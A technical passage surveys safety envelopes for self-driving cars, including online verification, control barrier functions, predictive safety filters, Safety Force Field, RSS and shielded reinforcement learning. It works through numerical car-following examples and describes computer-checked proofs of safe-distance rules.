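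Physical limits alone would make the sets far too large. An oncoming car could swerve across the centre line at any time, so the ego vehicle could never safely pass one on a two-lane road. Pek and colleagues therefore remove movements that would break traffic law. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) reprints their article and its list of rules. Drivers may not reverse, leave the road, change into a lane for oncoming traffic or exceed the speed limit by more than a set factor. They must also keep a safe distance when they follow the ego vehicle or merge in front of it. Pedestrians may use crossings, and those already walking towards the road may cross it roughly at right angles.

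Leaving out a rule makes the car more cautious but does not weaken the guarantee, because the software removes fewer movements from the road user's set. Including a rule that people often break is riskier. When the software detects a violation, it adds that behaviour to the set and searches for a new fallback, which may no longer exist by then.

Koschi describes three scenes that the team recorded in real traffic with a BMW and processed afterwards. In one, the ego vehicle's route turns left across a cycle lane and oncoming traffic. For about three seconds, the software could not rule out a collision with an oncoming car, so the fallback slowed the ego vehicle to a stop at the junction. Once a cyclist had passed, a new plan succeeded and the ego vehicle turned ahead of the oncoming traffic.

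In another scene, a man looking at his phone steps into the road. The standard rules exclude this behaviour, but the researchers had relaxed them for this pedestrian, and the ego vehicle slowed down in time. A driverless car would have to recognise his inattention by itself or allow for every pedestrian on the pavement stepping into the road.

The lane-change scene shows how a fallback can make an envelope more permissive. A car was approaching from behind in the left lane and could legally have accelerated, so there was no guarantee that the ego vehicle could complete the lane change. It could still start moving over, because its fallback led back into the right-hand lane. About a second later, the gap was large enough for it to finish the lane change.

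The team also tried a planner that ignored all other traffic. The check still kept the car to safe trajectories in the junction and pedestrian scenes, though the car had to brake at up to 6 m/s² at the junction. This supports the claim that the guarantee does not depend on the planner. It is weak evidence of how many accidents the method would prevent on the road, because there were only three scenes and the recorded road users could not respond to the car.

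Each check took 177 milliseconds on average. Pek and Althoff (2021) reduced this to less than 40 milliseconds in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Their software first tests whether braking alone would avoid a collision and plans a swerve only if it would not. They ran 127 experiments with a real BMW, using foam dummies and simulated road users as obstacles. One planner was designed to choose random speeds and weave from side to side. The car avoided a collision every time.

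Pek and Althoff then measured how often the check would interfere in ordinary traffic. They drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times and afterwards checked the human driver's inputs as if a planner had chosen them. On the drive with the most failures, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. They considered 47 of these failures justified, usually because the driver was too close to the car in front. The other 54 were false alarms, mostly because the software did not yet include the right-of-way rules.

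Drives averaged about 23 minutes, so 54 false alarms amount to more than two a minute, although some belonged to the same event. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports user studies with adaptive cruise control in which the check made passengers feel safer and more comfortable. But following a car is simpler than city driving, and right-of-way rules hardly matter for it.

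Verifying safety takes more computation when more road users are nearby. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore start with coarse, cautious sets and refine them while time remains. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) applies verification to planners that learn by trial and error, so that they carry out only verified actions.

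### Control barrier functions

Online verification accepts or rejects a stretch of planned driving. A control barrier function limits the command at each instant instead. Engineers define a function *h* of the current state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, give the standard condition, which in its simplest form is

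d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*,

where *k* is a positive constant. Far from danger, *h* may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A car that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, provided that it always has a command that satisfies the condition.

For car following, a suitable *h* is the gap that would remain if both vehicles braked to a stop from now on. Let *g* be the present gap, *v* the ego vehicle's speed, *u* the leader's speed, *b* the ego vehicle's emergency braking and *B* the leader's hardest braking. Then

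*h* = *g* + *u*²/2*B* − *v*²/2*b*.

For the lorry, *h* is 60 + 30.25 − 75 = 15.25 metres. The gap changes at the rate *u* − *v*, and both stopping distances change as the vehicles speed up or slow down. If the leader is braking at *B*, the terms containing *u* cancel. Writing *q* for the ego vehicle's acceleration leaves d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *q*/*b*), and the condition becomes

*q* ≤ *b*(*kh*/*v* − 1).

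When *h* reaches zero, the ego vehicle must brake at *b*, as in the RSS proper response. Before that, *k* determines how early it must slow down. Behind the lorry, the ego vehicle must already brake at 2.95 m/s² if *k* is 1 per second, but may still accelerate very slightly if *k* is 2 per second.

The software then makes the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality. If the planner outputs an acceleration *q*₀, the software chooses the permitted *q* that minimises (*q* − *q*₀)². Behind the lorry, it uses the planner's command if that is within the limit, and otherwise the limit itself. With steering and several neighbours there are more inequalities, but the problem is still small enough to solve many times a second.

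This version assumes that the lorry is braking as hard as it can at this very moment. If it is in fact holding its speed, the same calculation with *k* = 1 would let the ego vehicle accelerate at 1.45 m/s² instead of making it brake. Cosner and colleagues consider worst-case assumptions too cautious for traffic, where drivers share the work of avoiding a collision. Their responsibility-aware version gives each driver part of the condition. For the ego vehicle behind the lorry, that part is

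−*vq*/*b* + ½(*kh* + *u* − *v*) − *γ* ≥ 0.

The first term is the effect of the ego vehicle's acceleration on *h*. The middle term divides the remaining allowance equally between the two drivers, and *γ* shifts responsibility from one to the other. A positive *γ* means the ego vehicle must do more. The two drivers' values of *γ* must add up to at least zero, so that the original condition holds if both do their part.

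With *k* = 1 and equal responsibility, the ego vehicle could accelerate at 0.7 m/s², but the lorry could not brake harder than 1.3 m/s², a restriction nobody expects of the driver in front. Letting the lorry brake at 8 m/s² requires a *γ* of 18.4 for the ego vehicle, whose limit then returns to braking at 2.95 m/s². In this example, assuming the worst case makes the following driver fully responsible for whatever the leader does.

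Cosner and colleagues learn *γ* from recordings of human driving. They look for the smallest values under which the recorded drivers did their share, allowing actions that don't fit but penalizing them. A recording doesn't show whether a driver slowed down to stay safe or just wanted to, so the method needs further assumptions to separate the two. The proof also requires every driver to do the learned share, so someone who yields less than the recorded drivers can cause a crash that the worst-case version would have prevented.

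### Predictive safety filters

A barrier function considers only how fast the situation is getting worse now. A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead. In each cycle, it looks for a sequence of commands that begins as close as possible to the planner's command and keeps the car safe afterwards. If the planner proposes *c*ₚ, the filter solves

minimise (*c*₀ − *c*ₚ)², subject to *s*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) and every *s*ᵢ being safe.

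Here *c*₀, *c*₁ and so on are the commands, *s*ᵢ is the state after *i* steps, and *f* is a model of how the car moves. To guarantee safety beyond the last step, the sequence must also end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. The car carries out only *c*₀, then repeats the calculation.

Suppose the planner of the car behind the lorry keeps commanding an acceleration of 1 m/s², and the filter runs every 0.3 seconds and allows for the lorry braking at 8 m/s². The filter passes the command unchanged at 0 and 0.3 seconds because the car could still stop in time. At 0.6 seconds, it replaces the command with braking at about 1.2 m/s². The barrier function with *k* = 1 would have required much harder braking from the start. The filter intervenes later, which leaves the car less margin if the model or the assumed braking values are wrong.

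*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) uses such a filter on a simulated drifting car, whose rear tyres slide through the bend. A planner trained by trial and error proposes how tightly the car should turn, and the filter adjusts the proposal to keep the car on the track. The filter is also active during training, which lowers the risk of the car leaving the track while the planner learns. The combination followed the path more accurately than a conventional planner and needed less computing. The track had no other vehicles, so the test did not involve predicting what others will do, which is the hardest part of the problem in traffic.

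Even a successful correction may leave the car in a situation that the planner handles badly. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, therefore look for the states where the original policy will stay safe by itself, which they call its feasible set. They also look for recoverable states around this set, from which a corrected policy can safely bring the car back to it. A second network adds corrections only in recoverable states and switches off once the car is back in the feasible set.

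In 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, the method reduced safety incidents by 48% and largely preserved the original policy's driving performance. The mathematical guarantee applies to the exact sets, but the car estimates them with neural networks. About half of the incidents remained, so in practice the method makes a learned policy safer but does not provide a strict envelope.

### Safety Force Field

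NVIDIA's Safety Force Field gives every road user a safety procedure. For a car, this usually means braking at or above a minimum rate and steering along its lane. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee et al., 2019) defines a vehicle's claimed set as all the space and time it could take up while doing anything from this procedure to its hardest possible braking. If two claimed sets are about to overlap, both road users must carry out their safety procedures or do something at least as good.

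If two cars drive towards each other on a narrow road at 20 m/s, and each has a safety procedure that brakes at 6 m/s², each needs 33.3 metres to stop. Their claimed sets therefore touch when the cars are 66.7 metres apart, and both must then brake. When one car follows another, braking by the leader would not reduce the overlap, so only the follower has to act. If nothing changed, the ego vehicle's claimed set would meet the lorry's in 1.9 seconds, at a gap of 44.75 metres. The function *h* in the barrier example is also zero at this gap.

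The proof relies on a vehicle's claimed set not growing while the vehicle carries out its safety procedure. If every road user starts the procedure before the sets overlap, the sets never overlap and the vehicles can't collide. This basic version leaves out reaction time, but NVIDIA says the version for cars adds margins for it and for delays in other software.

Using areas in space and time also lets the car make some moves that RSS forbids. In a slow queue, a driver may have to push diagonally into the next lane before there is a clear gap. The car is then too close, both lengthwise and sideways, to the vehicle behind, so RSS classes the situation as dangerous. Nistér and colleagues check the two directions together and allow the move if the vehicles could still stop without touching.

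The two methods otherwise have a lot in common, including the idea that each driver is responsible for a prescribed response. Mobileye's *innovation requires originality* accuses NVIDIA of imitating RSS.

### How the methods compare with RSS

| Method | What it assumes about others | Computing load | What happens when no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | They keep within set limits and respond properly | A few formulas for each neighbour | The car brakes or looks for an evasive manoeuvre |
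| Online verification | They may make any legal movement | Under 40 to 177 ms per check in the Munich tests | The car continues with the last verified plan |
| Control barrier function | They do their worst, or a learned share of the work | A small optimisation | The inequalities have no solution, so engineers must add a fallback |
| Predictive safety filter | Whatever the prediction model contains | An optimisation over several steps | Engineers must add a fallback, such as the last workable plan |
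| Safety Force Field | They carry out their safety procedures in time | Overlap checks between claimed sets | The car brakes and follows its lane |

For a car following a lorry, all five methods can reduce to nearly the same check of whether the ego vehicle could stop behind the lorry if the lorry braked hard. Permissiveness on a motorway therefore depends more on the assumed braking values than on the choice of method. In the lorry example, lowering the ego vehicle's assumed braking from 6 to 4 m/s² would lengthen its stopping distance by 37.5 metres under any of the methods. The choice of method matters more in lane changes and at junctions, because online verification and Safety Force Field can account for the exact shape of the manoeuvre.

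Pek and Althoff argue that RSS cannot give a strong guarantee, because it depends on other drivers following common sense, and they may not. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness, since it depends on drivers obeying the law. Either guarantee can fail when a driver runs a red light. Pek and Althoff's does cover more kinds of behaviour, and engineers can widen the sets for a particular road user, as the team did for the man with the phone.

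If another driver has already broken the assumptions, there may be no action that meets the envelope's conditions. RSS then permits a swerve that doesn't endanger anyone else. Nistér and colleagues are more wary of evasive manoeuvres, which may fail or involve other vehicles. When cars are closing in from both sides, their method requires the ego vehicle to brake hard and follow the road. Drivers behind can predict this, but the ego vehicle could hit something that a swerve would have avoided. Online verification can include a swerve in its fallback only if the software has already checked it. If the other driver's violation has made that fallback unsafe and the software finds no replacement, the car still carries out the unsafe fallback.

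## How is a learned planner kept inside a safety envelope?

Engineers can apply a safety envelope to a learned policy by penalizing violations during training, restricting the actions the policy may choose, or changing its choice afterwards. Penalties only discourage violations, while restrictions on the action are hard limits as long as the check behind them is correct.

### Penalties and cost limits

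The easiest method, described earlier, is to include a penalty in the reward when the car crashes or drives too close. This requires no change to the learning algorithm and no model of the traffic. But the policy trades safety against everything else in the reward. Suppose a risky overtake earns 1 point for progress and ends in a crash once in 200 attempts. With a crash penalty of 100, the overtake is worth half a point on average, so a policy that has learned perfectly will take it. A penalty of 500 lowers the average to −1.5 points, but may also produce a car that hardly ever overtakes.

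The penalty weights are hard to set in practice. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) trained a planner on a simulated motorway, where it could keep its lane or move left or right. They penalised it for changing lanes and for failing to keep right, while a separate check prevented unsafe lane changes. Across 50 random combinations of weights, the planners were either fast with many violations or slow with few. Very large penalties don't solve this, because extreme rewards can make neural network training unstable.

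A limit on expected cost keeps safety separate from the rest of the reward. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, use one to teach a car to join a motorway from a slip road. The car earns rewards for merging and for matching the speed of the traffic, and incurs costs for collisions and risky positions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward *R* whose expected total cost *C* stays within a limit *η*. Lagrangian methods combine the two in one objective,

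*R* − *λ*(*C* − *η*),

where the Lagrange multiplier *λ* is a penalty weight that training adjusts. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Engineers therefore choose an acceptable cost instead of guessing a weight. Li and colleagues set the limit between 0 and 0.1, depending on how dense the traffic is and how much risk the passenger accepts.

The limit applies only to an average. If a crash counts as 1 and everything else as 0, a limit of 0.05 allows about one crash in every 20 trips, ignoring discounting. The policy may also exceed the limit for much of its training, while *λ* is still settling. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hard limits are difficult to enforce with such methods, and add a separate check on each action.

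### Restricting the action itself

Enforcing a hard limit requires checking, before the car acts, whether an action is safe in the present state. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), this check may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. An accepted action must also lead only to states in which the check will accept at least one further action, so a car that starts in such a state always has a safe action available.

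Action masking applies the safety check before the policy chooses. The software removes the unsafe actions, and a planner with Q-values takes the remaining action with the highest value. If the policy outputs probabilities, the software sets those of the unsafe actions to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. A policy might give 50% to speeding up, 20% to moving one lane left, 20% to keeping its lane and speed, and 10% to slowing down. If the first two are unsafe, the car keeps its lane and speed two times out of three and slows down otherwise.

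Action replacement lets the policy choose any action, then replaces unsafe choices with a random safe action or a fixed fallback. If a lane change would lead to a collision, the merging planner built by Li and colleagues slows down instead. The collision check assumes that other vehicles hold their speed, so it doesn't cover the worst case, and the trained planner still collided in 0.3 to 0.5% of test runs.

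Action projection replaces the policy's choice with the nearest permitted action. Barrier functions and predictive safety filters do this with acceleration, where the nearest value is easy to define. Projection is harder to apply to a list of five discrete actions, because neither "slower" nor "keep" is clearly closer to "lane left". Distances can be measured between whole trajectories, so the rule-based layer that Vitelli and colleagues built can replace a rejected trajectory with the closest acceptable one. The limit this layer enforces is only as reliable as its predictions, and the learned corrections of Guan and Li do not enforce a hard limit.

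Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. All three methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Neither task involves traffic, so the ranking may not hold for driving. Masking requires the software to find most of the safe actions quickly, so it suits discrete-action planners best.

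### How a shield is built

A shield is a runtime check that removes or replaces a policy's unsafe actions before the car executes them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically from a safety specification and a model of the surroundings.

The specification defines what must never happen. Engineers write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements with words such as "always" and "in the next step". Software translates it into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks whether the system has broken the rule. The model is a second automaton, which can leave out most details but must allow everything the real surroundings might do. A model for car following could record the gap in 5-metre increments along with both cars' speeds, and let the car in front brake or hold its speed at each time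 step.

The software combines the two automata into a game between the car and its surroundings. In each turn, the surroundings make a move, such as the leader braking, and the car responds with an action. The car loses if it breaks the rule. To solve the game, the software starts with the states in which the car has lost. It then adds every state where the surroundings can make a move that leaves the car no way to avoid a losing state, and repeats this step until there are none left to add. From any of the remaining states, the car can stay safe whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits only actions that lead to these states.

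The shield has to act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that fills at up to 2 litres a second, with a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow might make it overflow. For the same reason, a shield for a car must make the car brake long before the gap reaches zero.

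The shield blocks an action only if some behaviour allowed by its model of the environment could then force a violation. A coarse model includes behaviour that never occurs, so the shield blocks more actions than necessary. Omitting behaviour that does occur is worse, because the game counts anything outside the model as a win for the car, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Shields come in two forms. A pre-emptive shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions at each step. A corrective shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call "post-posed", sits between the policy and the car and replaces only unsafe choices. Engineers can add a corrective shield to a finished policy without retraining. The policy may also output a ranking of actions, from which the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. If the ranking covers every action, this gives the same result as a pre-emptive shield.

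In a small driving test, a simulated car learned to circle a block by choosing among eight headings. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

### How large the shield becomes

The shield in that test only had to model which sides of the car were close to a wall. Motorway traffic needs a much larger model, and Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the state and action. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this growth on a simulated motorway. Their car could change lanes, accelerate, brake or do nothing, and had to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. Their shield is a table of the permitted actions in each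 state.

| Lanes | Other vehicles in the model | Ego vehicle's speed | Shield entries | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Fixed | 358 | 0.1 s |
| 2 | 1 | Variable | 3,553 | 0.7 s |
| 3 | 2 | Fixed | 8,355 | Under 2.7 s |
| 3 | 2 | Variable | 232,216 | 50 s |

Letting the car change its speed made the table 10 times as large on two lanes and 28 times as large on three. With variable speed, adding both a third lane and a second vehicle made the table 65 times as large. If adding a fourth lane and a third vehicle multiplied it by 65 again, the table would have about 15 million entries. The computing time matters less, because the software builds the table once, before the car drives.

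A table with 232,216 entries is too long for a person to read, so Rieder and colleagues turn it into decision trees, which sort states through a series of yes-or-no questions. A single tree for the largest shield has 555 nodes. They shorten the explanation by using one tree to show how risky a state is and another to show which actions are allowed there. Even a readable shield can be wrong, and the car crashed a few times while training under the largest one because the model did not match the simulator exactly.

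Some shields are designed to allow a small risk. Rieder and colleagues calculate the probability that an action will lead to a violation even if the car acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits the action if this probability is no higher than a threshold, which they set to zero for the motorway. A higher threshold limits the risk of each action but does not rule out violations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that computes this kind of shield once and applies it as a mask at every training step. In a game where the agent must not slip into lava, thresholds of 1% and 0.1% prevented most violations but not all.

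In the method of Politowicz and colleagues, engineers list forbidden actions directly, using a few features of the state, without the model or the game. The policy is left to learn about situations the list doesn't cover. This saves a lot of work, but the policy has no hard limit in situations the engineers forgot.

Driving planners can also use a formula for safe distance and check each action as it comes up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the car is a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane and in the next one. The four yes-or-no results select one of 16 rows in a table of permitted actions. The table stays at 16 rows however many speeds and positions are possible, but it covers only four neighbouring vehicles at a time.

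### Five actions at 30 m/s

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane at 30 m/s, 75 metres behind a leader at the same speed. A car in the left lane is 15 metres behind the ego vehicle, travelling at 35 m/s. The check uses RSS with the original example values, including a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 4 m/s² for the following car. The actions "faster" and "slower" change the speed by 2 m/s. The Q-values are invented.

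| Action | Q-value | Distance required | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 9.0 | 86 m at 32 m/s | 75 m | Removed |
| Lane left | 8.6 | 113 m to the car behind | 15 m | Removed |
| Keep | 8.1 | 70 m | 75 m | Permitted |
| Slower | 6.5 | 54 m at 28 m/s | 75 m | Permitted |
| Lane right | 1.0 | – | No lane there | Removed |

Without the shield, the planner would choose "faster". For that action, the RSS formula requires a gap of about 86 metres, which is 9.7 metres of travel during the response time plus 132.8 metres of braking, minus the leader's 56.25 metres of braking. The shield removes "faster" and "lane left", so the planner chooses "keep", which has the highest remaining Q-value. A corrective shield that always substituted "slower" would also be safe here, but it would slow the car unnecessarily.

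This works only if the car can respond within 0.3 seconds. Suppose the planner decides once a second and nothing checks the car in between. If the leader brakes just after a decision, the ego vehicle carries on for almost a second. A response time of 1 second raises the safe distance to about 103 metres, so even keep fails. Keep doesn't need the allowance for acceleration, but it would still fail without it, because the safe distance would be 86 metres. A planner that decides twice a second, like Li and colleagues' planner, would need 79 metres under the full formula.

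Adding a faster check beneath the planner solves this, because the check can brake without waiting for the planner's next decision. If it responds within 0.3 seconds, 70 metres is enough again and the planner may choose keep. The guarantee then comes from the faster check, but the planner's own mask still reduces how often that check has to intervene.

### What the policy learns under a shield

A shield rules out some of the car's options, so the Q-values should change too. The usual training target includes the best Q-value in the next state, even if the shield would block the action it belongs to. Kalweit and colleagues restrict the maximum to permitted actions:

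*y* = *r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ must be permitted in *s*′.

A driving version of their small example shows the difference. The car can stay in its lane, which eventually earns 2 points, or move left. After moving left, it could drop back for 1 point or, if the shield did not forbid it, squeeze through a gap for 3. Without discounting, ordinary Q-learning gives the move left a value of 3, so the car moves left, cannot use the gap and earns only 1 point. The restricted update excludes the forbidden gap and gives the move left a value of 1, so the car stays in its lane and earns 2. The shield keeps the car safe in both cases.

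In the lane-changing simulation, a planner trained without the constraints and subject to them only when driving did not leave its starting lane in any of the training runs. The planner with the restricted update changed lanes, drove faster and broke none of the constraints.

The restricted update can also speed up learning, because the policy doesn't have to discover each forbidden path. In small branching problems, the restricted update needed 25% fewer samples than penalty-based Q-learning with one distracting branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten.

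With a corrective shield, engineers must also decide which action to credit with the reward. Suppose the policy picks "faster", the shield substitutes "keep", and the car earns 1 point. Crediting "keep" is accurate but teaches the policy nothing about "faster", while crediting "faster" teaches it that "faster" is harmless, which is true only while the shield is on. Engineers can also record "faster" with a penalty, which improved training in the pendulum and drone tasks that Krasowski and colleagues used. Alshiekh and colleagues found the opposite in a grid world, where shielded learners with a penalty settled on a worse route. The only learner to find the best route had no penalty and gave the shield three ranked choices. The best option seems to depend on the task.

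A policy trained with a shield may come to rely on it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this in a snake game by running each trained policy for 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. All the policies did about equally well with the shield on, but the one trained without a shield did best when it was off. That policy also beat those that had lost 100 points in training for every blocked action, so the penalty did not fully replace exposure to danger.

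*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports more encouraging results. Even after the researchers switched the shield off, agents that had started with it outperformed those that never had one, because it had helped them reach rare rewards early on. Phasing the shield out gradually worked better still. These agents still committed some violations, though far fewer than agents trained without a shield. A shield can therefore help a policy learn its task, but this doesn't make the policy safe to drive without one.

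Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a corrective shield must stay on after training, and *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) treats a policy's reliance on its safety filter as harmless if the filter stays on. This is reasonable for a driverless car as long as the shield works. But if perception misses a vehicle, the shield may not act, and the policy may have had little practice at avoiding danger by itself.

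*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained under a safety filter, or shield, can eventually perform its task as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The proof concerns performance after unlimited training, so it doesn't establish how long a real planner would have to train to reach that level.

### When no action is permitted

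Rieder and colleagues call a state critical if only some actions are acceptable, and dangerous if none are but no violation has happened yet. A shield that tolerates no risk and has a correct model keeps the car out of dangerous states if the car starts in a safe one. On the road, another driver who cuts in too closely can still put the car in a dangerous state.

A short list of actions can cause the same problem. In the example with one decision a second, the "slower" action also fails, because at 28 m/s the car would need 85 metres. All five actions are then forbidden, even though the car could restore a safe distance by braking at 4 m/s² for one second. That would bring it down to 26 m/s, where it needs 69 metres and has 77. Adding a hard-braking action to the list would solve this.

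Engineers have to choose a fallback for cases where no action passes the safety check. The shield that Rieder and colleagues use then permits only the least risky action. When all four distance checks fail in the table that Yan and colleagues use, the car can only hold its current speed, even though the car ahead is already too close, because the table rules out slowing down whenever the car behind is too near. RSS would require the ego vehicle to brake, because the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance. Holding speed and braking could both end in a collision, so the software should not treat either fallback as an action that has passed the check.

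Training also needs a rule for these states, because the restricted update cannot take a maximum over an empty list. Engineers can use the Q-value of the fallback action instead. They should probably also add a large penalty, since otherwise the policy has little reason to avoid situations where only the fallback is left.

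## What does a safety envelope guarantee, and where does the guarantee stop?

A safety envelope guarantees that the prescribed response will avoid a collision if the state is safe now, the measurements and parameter values are right, and other road users keep within stated limits. For RSS, *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) states this as a lemma called conditional safety. Guarantees for the other envelopes have the same form, with different limits on what other road users may do.

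The guarantee doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it holds even for a neural network that nobody can interpret. It also doesn't depend on test mileage. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car makes a fatal error less than once in a billion hours. Engineers would have to repeat that driving after every change to the planning software, but a proof about the envelope would still hold.

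But the safety argument for RSS also depends on an assumption that can't be proved mathematically. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) divides the argument into a theorem, that no collision happens if all vehicles follow the rules, and the assumption that all vehicles do follow them.

### No crash, no crash caused, no blame

The claim that a car will never crash is different from the claims that it will never cause a crash and that nobody can blame it for one. A car boxed in on a motorway can follow every rule and still be hit if a neighbouring car steers into it. It has then crashed without causing the crash, and under RSS the other car is to blame.

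RSS rules out all crashes only if everyone complies, a situation that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call utopia. For a single lane, they prove that there would be no crashes if every driver responded properly, braked no harder than the assumed limit and never rolled backwards. This is a useful test of the rules, because rules that allowed crashes even when everyone obeyed them would be faulty, but it doesn't predict what will happen in traffic. Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to end accidents while other drivers, especially human ones, may ignore it.

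*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) states precisely how RSS defines blame. A car is responsible for a crash if it departed from the rules at any time between the start of the dangerous situation and the impact. A car that always follows the rules is therefore never responsible, however often it crashes. The departure need not have caused the crash. If the boxed-in car drifts slightly left when it should hold straight, it shares responsibility for the collision on that side, even if the neighbour would have hit it anyway.

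Roohi and colleagues leave open whether every crash has at least one responsible party. Each car observes the other with some delay, so the two may identify different moments as the start of the danger. None of the nine verification tools the team examined could even express the problem.

People may also reject the way RSS assigns blame. Mobileye describes a car that pulls out of a side road and can no longer stop, while a car on the main road still has room to brake behind it. RSS then requires only the car on the main road to brake, so that car can bear all the blame for a crash. Mobileye accepts that many people would also blame the driver who pulled out, but argues that RSS never clears a self-driving car that human judgement would blame. That defence holds if the self-driving car is on the main road, because it has to brake, but RSS seems to clear a self-driving car that pulls out, even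 though many people would blame it.

### What the computer-checked proofs cover

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved the car-following rule by hand. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Megan Strauss and Stefan Mitsch proved it with KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

Their model is a loop. If the gap is at least the safe distance, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. Otherwise the following car must brake at *b* or harder. The cars then move for up to the response time, and the loop repeats. The proof rests on a condition that stays true however often the loop runs. If *x* is the position of the ego vehicle and *y* that of the leader, the condition is

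*x* + *v*²/2*b* ≤ *y* + *u*²/2*B*.

In words, the point where the ego vehicle could stop is never beyond the point where the leader could stop.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible. If the starting gap is any smaller, some behaviour that the rules permit ends in a collision. Engineers who find RSS too cautious therefore have to change one of the assumptions if they want to shorten the distance and keep the guarantee.

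Another proof covers two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both must brake. With the example values used earlier (a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s²), two cars each travelling at 20 m/s need about 118 metres between them.

These proofs are about a model, so Strauss and Mitsch also had to connect the model to software. The model leaves many choices open, such as how hard to accelerate when the gap is safe. They chose a specific controller and showed how to prove that the model permits everything it does. They then translated controllers of this kind into Python, using a translation they had proved cannot add new behaviour. The safety proof therefore carries over to the code. If a model has not been proved safe, a crash found while testing its code exposes a fault in the model. The translation proof treats Python's numbers as exact,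 so it does not cover rounding errors.

Finally, they derived a monitor, a formula that checks whether each step the cars take is one the model allows. In one simulation, they gave the following car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented a collision, but the faulty controller carried on and the car hit the leader. On the road, such a monitor could detect that the proof no longer applies, though perhaps too late to prevent a collision.

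The proofs cover movement along a lane. Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways movement for later work, because a car can switch from drifting left to drifting right without stopping in between. They also leave out tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to solve.

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) uses KeYmaera X to verify a safety controller that checks a separate planner. The model lets the planner request any acceleration within set limits, so the proof covers a learned policy as well as a conventional one. The safety controller can brake harder than the planner, and it must not let the car exceed a critical speed at a critical position. At a red light, for example, that speed is zero. The team proved five versions of the controller with slightly different decision rules, and found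 that small changes to the rules created dangerous edge cases. The assumptions each proof needed can become part of the definition of where and when the car may drive.

### A collision in the middle of braking

The RSS formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop. Koopman and colleagues point out that a following car with better brakes than the car ahead can hit that car while braking, even if its own stopping point would be safely behind the other's.

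Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The leader brakes at 4 m/s². The ego vehicle keeps its speed for one second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 30 + 56.25 = 86.25 metres to stop, and the leader needs 112.5. The original formula gives −26.25 metres, which counts as zero, so the cars could supposedly drive with no gap between them.

In fact, the leader loses 4 m/s during the first second, and the gap shrinks by 2 metres. The ego vehicle is now 4 m/s faster. It sheds this difference at 4 m/s², because it brakes that much harder than the leader, and the gap shrinks by another 2 metres in the process. It therefore needs 4 metres at the start:

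| Time | Leader's speed | Ego vehicle's speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 4 m |
| 1 s | 26 m/s | 30 m/s | 2 m |
| 2 s | 22 m/s | 22 m/s | 0 m |
| 3 s | 18 m/s | 14 m/s | 2 m |

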